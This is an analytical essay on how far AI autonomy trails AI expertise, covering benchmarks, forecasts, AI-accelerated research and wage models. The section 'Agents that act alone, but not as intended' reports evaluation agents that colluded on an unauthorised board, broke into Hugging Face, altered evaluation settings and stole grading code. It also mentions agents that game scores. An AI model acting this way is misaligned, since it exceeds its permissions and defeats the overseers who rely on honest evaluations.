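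The index originally contained 240 projects in 23 fields, so 2.5% is six projects and 41.3% would be 99. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article breaks down the failures in the first round. In 45.6% of them, the agent's finished work fell below professional standards, and in 35.7% the files were incomplete or malformed. An agent can avoid many of these file problems by checking its work before delivery. That may help explain why scores rose so fast, although nobody has published the same breakdown for Fable 5.2.

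The index is the strongest evidence that AI is gaining autonomy outside software. A year ago, a client who gave an agent a whole project would almost always have wasted the money. Now the agent produces professional-quality work about four times in ten, though the client must still check which projects meet that standard.

### Why the results disagree

Results for the same generation of agents can range from a working week of work to two hours to complete failure only if the tests measure different things.

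| Test | What the agent receives | Who judges | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A self-contained task with clear criteria | A program | 50% success at about a working week |
| METR's evaluation design | An open-ended request | METR's researchers | No useful designs |
| OpenAI's delegated research | Whatever its researchers choose to delegate | OpenAI | 46% success at 2–4 hours |
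| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's project | A comparison with professional work | 41.3% of projects |
| Epoch's own work | A new employee's assignment | Epoch's staff | 65% of the rubric in October; no model up to standard in October or November |

Clear instructions make the largest difference. METR writes its tasks so that someone who knows nothing about a project can start at once, which is fair to both people and agents. Jobs rarely come with such complete instructions. An employee has to know why the client hated the last version, which colleague to ask, and whether the numbers in the shared folder are out of date. METR therefore compares its time horizons with what a new hire or an outside contractor could do. Work that takes a newcomer a week may take someone who knows the project a day.

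Who or what grades the work matters almost as much. Automated software tests don't detect code that is unreadable or impossible to maintain. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score. Epoch's reviewers noticed clutter, which a program would probably have missed.

A 50% pass mark is convenient for measurement, but very few employers would keep a worker who failed half their tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares figures at 80% success. He puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, which is close to the rough estimate above, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about a full working day, and 41 times as long for Google.

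Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Its longer horizons are estimated from the models' scores on a general index of ability, not measured directly. Some real assignments may also be impossible, and an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to them. Naam has replied to this objection. The agent with a 40-hour horizon completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. If 10% of the tasks it receives were impossible, its 80% horizon would fall from eight hours to about 3½, and at 20% it would have no 80% horizon, however skilled it is.

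But impossible assignments are part of most jobs, and a good employee quickly says when the data don't exist. An agent that writes a confident report anyway has failed in a way that matters to the employer. So even if bad assignments explain much of Naam's gap, the agents may be no more dependable than the figures suggest.

The choice of tasks, by contrast, can make AI look less capable than it is. METR mostly designs tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do within a year or two. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will keep failing most of those that remain, even while they take over more of the job. The Remote Labor Index is more useful for following progress, because the 2.5%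 and the 41.3% are scores on the same benchmark. But developers can train models with a well-known benchmark in mind.

Task length may not be the right measure of what AI can do in paid work. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, even though expensive jobs presumably take longer. This is a reason to be careful with any single figure for autonomy. An agent that could take over the work of an accountant with orderly records could be useless to one who keeps the important details in her head.

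### Is this already a kind of AGI?

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, thinks the best models are close enough to AGI to deserve a version of the name. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most complete jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it is general and often expert but still much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

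In Mollick's most relevant test, he asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, wrote the first issues, proposed prices and drew up a marketing plan. It estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

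Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced this at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that Fable would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. Fable also lacked the systems it needed to keep the business running. He suspects he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. He concludes that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, "we are likely not there yet".

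Fable also rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, wrote about each of the 35 major works on the reading list and had other agents check its facts. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the project would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the second was a childish game, and some interpretations of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't notice any of them itself.

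Epoch's results and Naam's figures support the opposite view, that impressive demonstrations are weak evidence of whether anyone can depend on these systems. Mantell and Stewart quote Epoch's researchers as concluding that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Mollick gives Fable credit for work that he can fix in a few minutes, while Epoch counts such work as a failure. Mollick's standard is reasonable for an artificial expert, whose user is there to ask for changes, but Epoch's is better for autonomous AGI, because nobody may look at the work until it has caused a problem.

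The term "jagged AGI" therefore fairly describes how broad and expert these models are. Using it to mean that autonomous AGI has arrived would be misleading, and Mollick doesn't use it that way.

### Agents that act alone, but not as intended

All these tests measure success at tasks people wanted done, but an agent can also be very effective at something nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

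The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the evaluation would be scored more than to steal the answers. On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to reach OpenAI's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

The agents in the incident kept to an aim over many steps, shared what they learned and built on one another's work. An agent would also need these abilities to run a long project, and in that sense the incident is evidence of considerable autonomy. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could have run a company, because breaking into a computer system gives quicker and clearer feedback than running a company does.

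Running many agents also helps an attacker far more than an employer. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1-in-200 chance of finding a way in, and any that succeeds shares it with the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. With the same success rate, an employer who gave 1,200 agents one task each would get about six finished tasks. Agents can therefore be dangerous as a group well before any one of them is a dependable worker.

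The incident also complicates the definition of autonomy as what a system can do and what people allow it to do, because OpenAI hadn't allowed any of this. A company that keeps its AI in an advisory role by withholding permission is relying on the system to stay within the limits, or on barriers it can't get past. Hugging Face wasn't the only outside organisation affected by an evaluation that year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website while another organisation was testing their alignment.

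Many agents stop to ask when they should. Fable asked Mollick before sending public-records requests to local governments. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. This is arguably better behaviour than finishing the job alone, but it would score lower on a test that counts only unassisted completions. METR's staff also have to review suspicious runs by hand to find agents that got a high score without doing the task. An agent with a longer horizon can therefore do more alone but may still not do what its owner meant.

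### How far autonomy trails expertise

Where rules are fixed and feedback is clear, the gap between expertise and autonomy is fairly small. Agents can often finish a week of well-specified programming, and they can play Slay the Spire, a long strategy video game, without help. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. Top human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest difficulty.

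The gap is wide in professional work, but it is closing quickly on at least one measure. The best agent now completes about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard, compared with one in 40 a year earlier. Reliability has improved much less. If someone at OpenAI split an eight-hour day into 30 assignments of 16 minutes each and gave them all to an agent, about six would come back done badly, and she would have to check all 30 to find them.

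The gap is widest where the agent has to decide what is worth doing. An Anthropic model found the central idea for a faster 3-SAT algorithm without human input, yet no model has designed an evaluation that METR wanted to use. None of these tests has shown an agent running an organisation for months, which people of ordinary ability routinely do.

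## What order did forecasters expect, and how long might the interval last?

In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to take over truck driving and shop work about two decades before they could match the best young mathematicians. Ten years later, AI has helped solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, while people still drive most trucks and run most shops. The forecasters misjudged the order as well as the speed, which is a reason to be wary of any estimate of how soon autonomous AGI will follow.

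### Truck drivers before mathematicians

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied, about a fifth of those invited, estimated when AI could perform various tasks and jobs. The middle column gives the year by which their combined forecast reached a 50% chance that AI could do each one.

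| Task or job | Forecast | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | The date passed without such a robot |
| Writing a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks haul freight on a few American routes |
| Selling in a shop | 2031 | People do most of the work |
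| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | AI beat the best human score in 2025 |
| Surgery | 2053 | Surgeons do the work |
| Finding and proving theorems fit for top journals | about 2059 | AI proves them, but people choose most of the problems |
| AI research | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied | Claude leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic |

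The forecast dates roughly follow how much schooling people need for each task, which, given Moravec's paradox, is probably a poor guide to when machines will manage it. The Putnam forecast, for example, was 25 years too late. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student.

If proving theorems is enough, the forecast for mathematical research was more than 30 years too late. But Grace and colleagues asked about a system that would also come up with the theorems and work "routinely and autonomously". AI has shown the expertise this milestone requires before the autonomy.

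Respondents' mistake about their own profession may be more consequential. In every region, they expected AI research to be automated decades after truck driving, retail and surgery. If they had been right, AI could have become expert at almost everything else without speeding up the arrival of autonomous AGI. Their median estimate was also only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

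The answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but they expected it to take 122 years for machines to do the same for every occupation. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date for all tasks moved up to 2047 and the date for all occupations to 2116, still about 70 years apart. These answers are inconsistent, since the two questions are logically almost the same, but they may reflect a sensible intuition that a job is more than a list of tasks. The agents of 2026 lend that intuition some support, because they do well on self-contained tasks but badly as employees.

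### Narrow systems before broad ones

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer to asking about the interval. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when a collection of AI systems could do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. They also asked when a single, broadly capable system could do so. The median answers were 25 years for the collection and 32.5 years for the single system, an interval of 7.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

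A collection of systems can do whatever its best member can, so it can't arrive later than a single system that does the same tasks. Yet for 90% of tasks, the average forecast was 65 years for the collection and 61 for the single system, probably because a few respondents gave very large numbers. This is one reason to prefer the medians, and it suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully about the difference between the two.

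The interval that Gruetzemacher and colleagues described between specialised and general systems largely failed to appear, because the leading artificial experts of 2026 are general models. These models' autonomy lags behind their expertise and breadth, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask about autonomy.

### Forecasts that came due in 2026

More recent forecasters had language models to study, but most still expected slower progress than occurred. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32%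 on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

A computer can check FrontierMath answers, so that result mainly shows that forecasters underestimated AI's expertise. They also underestimated sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Neither result shows whether anyone foresaw how slowly reliability would improve. Company leaders' forecasts came closest, but they have a commercial reason to promise fast progress, and their judgement has been tested over only 18 unusually fast months.

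The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago sceptics like him found it implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They said that people would first see AI agents escape containment and conspire to hack websites. AI would then solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and that would be the time to panic.

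Both signs came within about two months. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth external force acts on it. People also made crucial contributions, and they dispute the credit. Aaronson concludes that the transformation has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", noting that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

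He is right to hold people to signs they named in advance, because anyone can find a reason afterwards why an event doesn't count. The sceptics were also right that warnings would come before autonomous AGI. But they never said how long before, and they assumed that people would use the time.

### When AI speeds up AI research

An AI that is expert in AI research does far more to bring autonomous AGI closer than one that is expert in medicine, because its work produces better models, including the ones that run agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI has sped up AI research.

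METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

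The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's score on it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

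METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power that companies use to train models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But AI working fully on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so much of the speed-up must come from AI that researchers direct. An artificial expert can therefore shorten the interval without being autonomous.

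Readers have to take much of this on trust, including the main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, is that the information could accelerate other developers.

Anthropic's public account was more modest than its private one. In August, the public version said that AI had made research much faster but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly below a twofold speedup. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

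In May, METR (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields by itself. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

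An experiment would be better evidence than an index, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of one. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

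The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. That comparison has become difficult to make. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many programmers refused to join METR's newer trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR's earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, had found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 20%. The pilot also tested AI on the kind of work it does best, where the result (a program's running time) is easy to measure.

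### Does twice the progress need ten times the labour?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much in three steps. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Suppose they normally account for between half and two thirds of progress. To double the total, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, since both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
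2. To find better algorithms, researchers need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, algorithms improve two to three times as fast only if labour increases four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After several months of faster progress, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, perhaps ten times as much as they would have without AI.

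On this estimate, each researcher gets about ten days of work done each day. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, but this is weak support, since METR's May review found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic revealed little, partly because people estimate such gains badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of all the staff's work very unlikely.

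The square root in the second step also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose instead that experiments take 30% of a project's time and nothing can shorten them. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up of everything else makes the project 2.7 times as fast (1/(0.3 + 0.07)). The square-root formula gives 3.2, a difference too small to detect with present data.

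When AI makes researchers 100 times as fast, algorithms improve ten times as fast under the square-root formula, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With fixed experiments, they improve only 3.3 times as fast and can never go much beyond that. The interval could therefore end abruptly under the square-root formula, while with fixed experiments most of the acceleration has already happened by that point.

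The truth probably lies between them, because better researchers also design smaller experiments and skip useless ones. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this crucial judgement.

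### From a week of work to a year

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around this kind of feedback. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and does any programming task as well as the best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August, once AI also has good judgement about which experiments to run. By November AI is vastly better than people at AI research, and by December it is vastly better at every intellectual task.

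In this scenario, artificial experts arrive first and autonomous AGI follows in less than a year. Its authors presented it as one plausible course of events, and their median dates were later. Mowshowitz nevertheless reads METR's findings as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. If that trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

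Extrapolating from time horizons gives a more cautious estimate. On METR's tests, the best agents now complete 40-hour tasks half the time. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, which is 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach a year of work. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months, until about August 2028, or ten months if the pace doubles.

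The result depends greatly on which measurements are included. The last two rows of the table use rough horizons inferred from OpenAI's reports on the research tasks its staff gave to agents between March and October 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Time per doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success (40 hours) | 5.6 | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| The same, at double the pace | 5.6 | 1.8 months | 10 months |
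| METR's tests, 80% success (about 8 hours) | 8.0 | 3.6 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI's delegated research, 50% success (2¼ hours) | 9.8 | about 5 months | about 4 years |
| OpenAI's delegated research, 80% success (16 minutes) | 12.9 | about 23 months | about 25 years |

The 25-year figure is too uncertain to plan around, because it rests on an improvement from 13 minutes to 16 between two uncertain estimates. But that row is still more relevant than the first to someone who wants a dependable employee. The trend in the first row may not last either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown, but still took the trend to suggest a median of three years to AGI, or about the start of 2029.

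The doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic that METR describes began in late 2025, so the recent growth in time horizons presumably already includes much of it. Reaching 2,000 hours in ten months would therefore require AI to double the pace again.

All five rows also leave out judgement. An agent could complete a year-long programming task and still be unable to judge whether the program was worth writing. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so that measurement leaves out judgement too. If judgement improves more slowly than performance on such tasks, more capable models will arrive sooner, but their autonomy will not increase at the same rate.

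Compute and time are also constraints. Longer runs need more computing power, and developers need results from year-long projects to train agents on them. AI can simulate some of these projects, but real outcomes, such as whether customers renew a contract after a year, take that long to observe. METR would likewise have to pay someone for a year to measure how long a 2,000-hour task takes people, or else estimate the time.

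Finally, a year in a job differs from a single 2,000-hour task. Most employees can divide the year into pieces of a few days and correct mistakes between them, so an agent with a horizon well below 2,000 hours might manage. But the job is also harder in some ways, because nobody writes out the pieces in advance and what a worker learns in March affects what she does in October. The extrapolated date could therefore be too early or too late, and is at best a rough estimate for one of the abilities that autonomous AGI needs.

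### Reasons to expect a long interval

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, gives technical reasons to expect a long wait. One, an extension of Moravec's paradox, is that abilities such as keeping a long plan on course in a messy setting may need far more computing power than abstract reasoning. Another is that research requires experiments as well as ideas, so automated researchers can't make rapid progress just by thinking faster. Erdil has also argued that each major new ability has required several tenfold increases in computing power, and that companies will run short of money and electricity for further increases around 2030.

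The events of 2026 weakened the first argument. Models started to learn from practice and did well in unfamiliar environments, where Erdil's view would predict slow progress. His second argument still stands, because the doubling METR found is roughly what we would expect if experiments were soon going to limit progress. Nobody can test the third until spending growth slows.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead base their forecast on how technologies spread. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed, and people and institutions set the speed of adoption. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, train its staff, settle who is liable and change its routines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, with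 people remaining in control and spending more of their time supervising AI.

Their argument is mostly about deployment and transformation, so even a superhuman AI researcher inside Anthropic next year wouldn't refute it. It works best for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and the law requires a human decision. It is weakest for AI companies, which already use their own models in research and need nobody's permission to do so.

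In one of their more specific predictions, they doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success at raising donations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence against this prediction. It isn't conclusive, because giving to charity needn't be against one's interests, but it also counts against the broader view that AI has little room to surpass people at such skills.

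AI sales have also grown faster than one would expect of a slow-spreading technology, but they remain small compared with wages. Employers worldwide pay their workers something like $50 trillion a year, about 500 times the $100 billion in AI revenue that Todd counted. Even if AI revenue tripled every year, it would take nearly six years to reach that sum, and no industry of that size has ever grown so fast. So on this measure, even a very optimistic forecast puts the replacement of most human work in the 2030s.

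Erdil's point about money and electricity implies that an interval of three years and one of thirty may both be more likely than one of twelve. AI companies are now increasing their computing power at a rate they can't sustain for long, while their models help them to use it better. If that is enough to produce autonomous AGI, it will probably do so within a few years. If it isn't, progress could slow sharply in the 2030s, and the interval could last for decades.

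## How does society change while expert AI still depends on people?

If artificial experts arrive before autonomous AGI, expert advice becomes cheap while people still make the decisions, run the experiments and take responsibility for the results. A hospital with superhuman diagnostic AI on every screen still has the same number of nurses and operating theatres. The effects on pay, science and safety during this period therefore depend largely on which human contributions stay scarce.

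### Who gains from free advice

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives the most precise prediction about pay. It models an economy of people who do mental work and differ only in how much they know. A person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Every project contains one problem and produces one unit of output if somebody solves it.

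People who know little become "workers", who take on projects and ask for help when they get stuck. People who know a lot become "solvers", who spend all their time helping. Answering a question takes a fraction *h* of the time a project takes, so the number of workers that one solver can support is

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

where *z* is the workers' knowledge. If *h* is ½ and the workers can solve half their problems, one solver can support four of them.

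AI adds machines with the same level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can take on projects and answer questions, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, either because it can't do more or because the law forbids it. Computing power is plentiful, so there are more machines than people for them to work with.

Suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, *h* is ½, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. The model then gives these wages, in units of output.

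| Problems a person can solve alone | Before AI | With AI that only advises | With autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Someone who can solve nothing alone gains most from AI that only advises. With its advice, she succeeds on 85% of projects. The advice is free because spare machines have no other use, and firms compete for her time until she receives everything she produces, on average 0.85 of a project's value. If the AI is autonomous, it could earn that 0.85 on a project of its own, so a firm has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. One machine can advise two such workers, who together produce 1.7. After the firm has paid for the machine, each worker gets about 0.43.

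For someone who can solve every problem, the effect is the reverse. AI that only advises takes over most of the questions people used to bring her, so her wage falls. Autonomous AI instead gives her machines to work with. Each needs her help with only 15% of its problems, so she can support about 13. Each machine produces one unit with her help and costs 0.85, which leaves her 0.15 per machine, or 2.00 in total.

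Autonomous AI also produces far more, because every machine is in use. With three machines for every person, output per person would be about 3.3 in this example, compared with 0.87 when AI only advises and 0.69 before AI. But most of the 3.3 would go to the owners of the machines, and the average wage would be 0.71. If AI only advised and its advice were free, the whole 0.87 would go to wages. Ide and Talamàs prove the general pattern for any spread of knowledge, as long as questions don't take too much of a solver's time. They conclude that a government deciding how much autonomy to allow must choose between higher output and lower inequality.

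The model assumes that there is always another project worth doing, so nobody is unemployed. It also assumes that all firms can rent the same AI at a competitive price. If one company owned the only good adviser, it could charge a high price for it and keep much of the novice's gain. At the end of 2026, several companies sell models of similar ability, which gives some protection against this.

Researchers have observed parts of this pattern. In experiments with AI assistants, the least skilled people usually improve most. Job advertisements fit the last column of the table better. Ide and Talamàs cite a study by Berger and colleagues, who found fewer openings for entry-level office staff and more for executives after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Employers may have treated even an early chatbot as a cheap junior colleague, although rising interest rates could explain some of the change.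 Neither kind of study measures pay across an economy, so the wages in the table are still predictions.

### Nurses, cab drivers and the price of expertise

The labour economist David Autor hopes that AI advice will rebuild the middle class. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he argues that computers made information abundant, which raised the value of the professionals who make decisions with it. AI could lower that value by helping people with less training make some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers and professors now keep for themselves.

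His model for this is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Better electronic records helped, but the main cause was that nurses and doctors set up training programmes, created a certificate and fought the American Medical Association for changes in the law.

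One objection is that experts earn a lot because there are few of them. Autor makes the point himself by comparing air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but the controllers earn about four times as much because their job takes years to learn. If an AI adviser lets a million more people diagnose illness, diagnosis will pay less. Navigation apps have already lowered the pay of London's cab drivers, who spent years memorising the streets. Autor calls the danger "the devaluation of expertise" and describes a world where nobody's labour is special and most wealth goes to the owners of AI patents.

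He replies that a tool is most useful to someone who already has some training. A video about replacing a fuse box helps an electrician, but an amateur whose wiring differs from that in the video could get a shock. An experienced nurse with an AI adviser might manage an unfamiliar catheter, but he wouldn't trust a stranger with the same adviser to do it.

The hope and the objection largely describe the same change. The nurse's pay rises and the doctor's falls because the nurse can do some of the doctor's work, and patients pay less. Whether that rebuilds a middle class depends on whether training still raises pay, and the table above is discouraging. Everyone who relies on the AI adviser earns 0.85, whether they can solve none of the problems alone or up to about 73% of them, so years of study within that range would not raise their pay.

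Ide and Talamàs treat knowledge as fixed, so they don't ask whether people would keep studying. They also assume that a novice can use any correct answer, which Autor denies. He is probably right about work on catheters and fuse boxes, where the person has to notice that something looks wrong and have the skill to fix it. His argument is weaker for contracts, tax returns and computer code, where an AI can see everything relevant and its user needs to know less as its advice improves.

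### The part that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law limits how far cheap expertise can speed up research. Take a project of 100 days. AI does 80 days' worth of reading, coding and analysis 20 times as fast, in four days, and the remaining 20 days in the laboratory don't change. The project takes 24 days, so it runs about 4.2 times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) ≈ 4.2

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 20 of them in the laboratory, and an AI cuts the other 80 days of work to 4. The project then takes 24 days, about 4.2 times the original speed. An infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5 times. Halving the laboratory time instead would cut the project to 14 days, or 7.1 times the original speed. Because the laboratory now takes 83% of the time, a second technician may be worth more than a better model.

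The calculation above applies to a single project with no others waiting. Suppose instead that a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI helps its scientists go from proposing ten a month to forty. The laboratory still tests ten, and its backlog grows by thirty a month. It gains only if the scientists choose a better ten than before, so judging which ideas are promising becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate.

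For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

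Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the savings on checking its output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. People tend to judge their own productivity badly, so the reported shift in the bottleneck is probably more reliable than the seven-hour estimate.

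Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers gave 400 social scientists free access to the coding agent Claude Code for two months and followed them and a control group for six. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Social scientists who had chosen to adopt such agents did produce more research than those who hadn't, but that comparison can mislead because keen researchers may also be the keenest to try new tools. The trial avoids this problem by assigning access at random.

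Six months is a short time in social science, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. Regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in the survey also rose from 20% to 40% while the trial was running, and any adoption by the control group would have made the two groups more alike. The result is therefore good evidence that AI makes projects easier to start, but only weak evidence that it doesn't help to finish them.

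Fields differ in how much of their work is physical. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and modelled how much AI could speed up research. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities and rise as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios, not forecasts. By the arithmetic above, a 15-fold gain is possible only where the remaining human and physical work takes less than a fifteenth of the time, which is plausible in statistics but impossible in a clinical trial.

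### When readers and jobs run short
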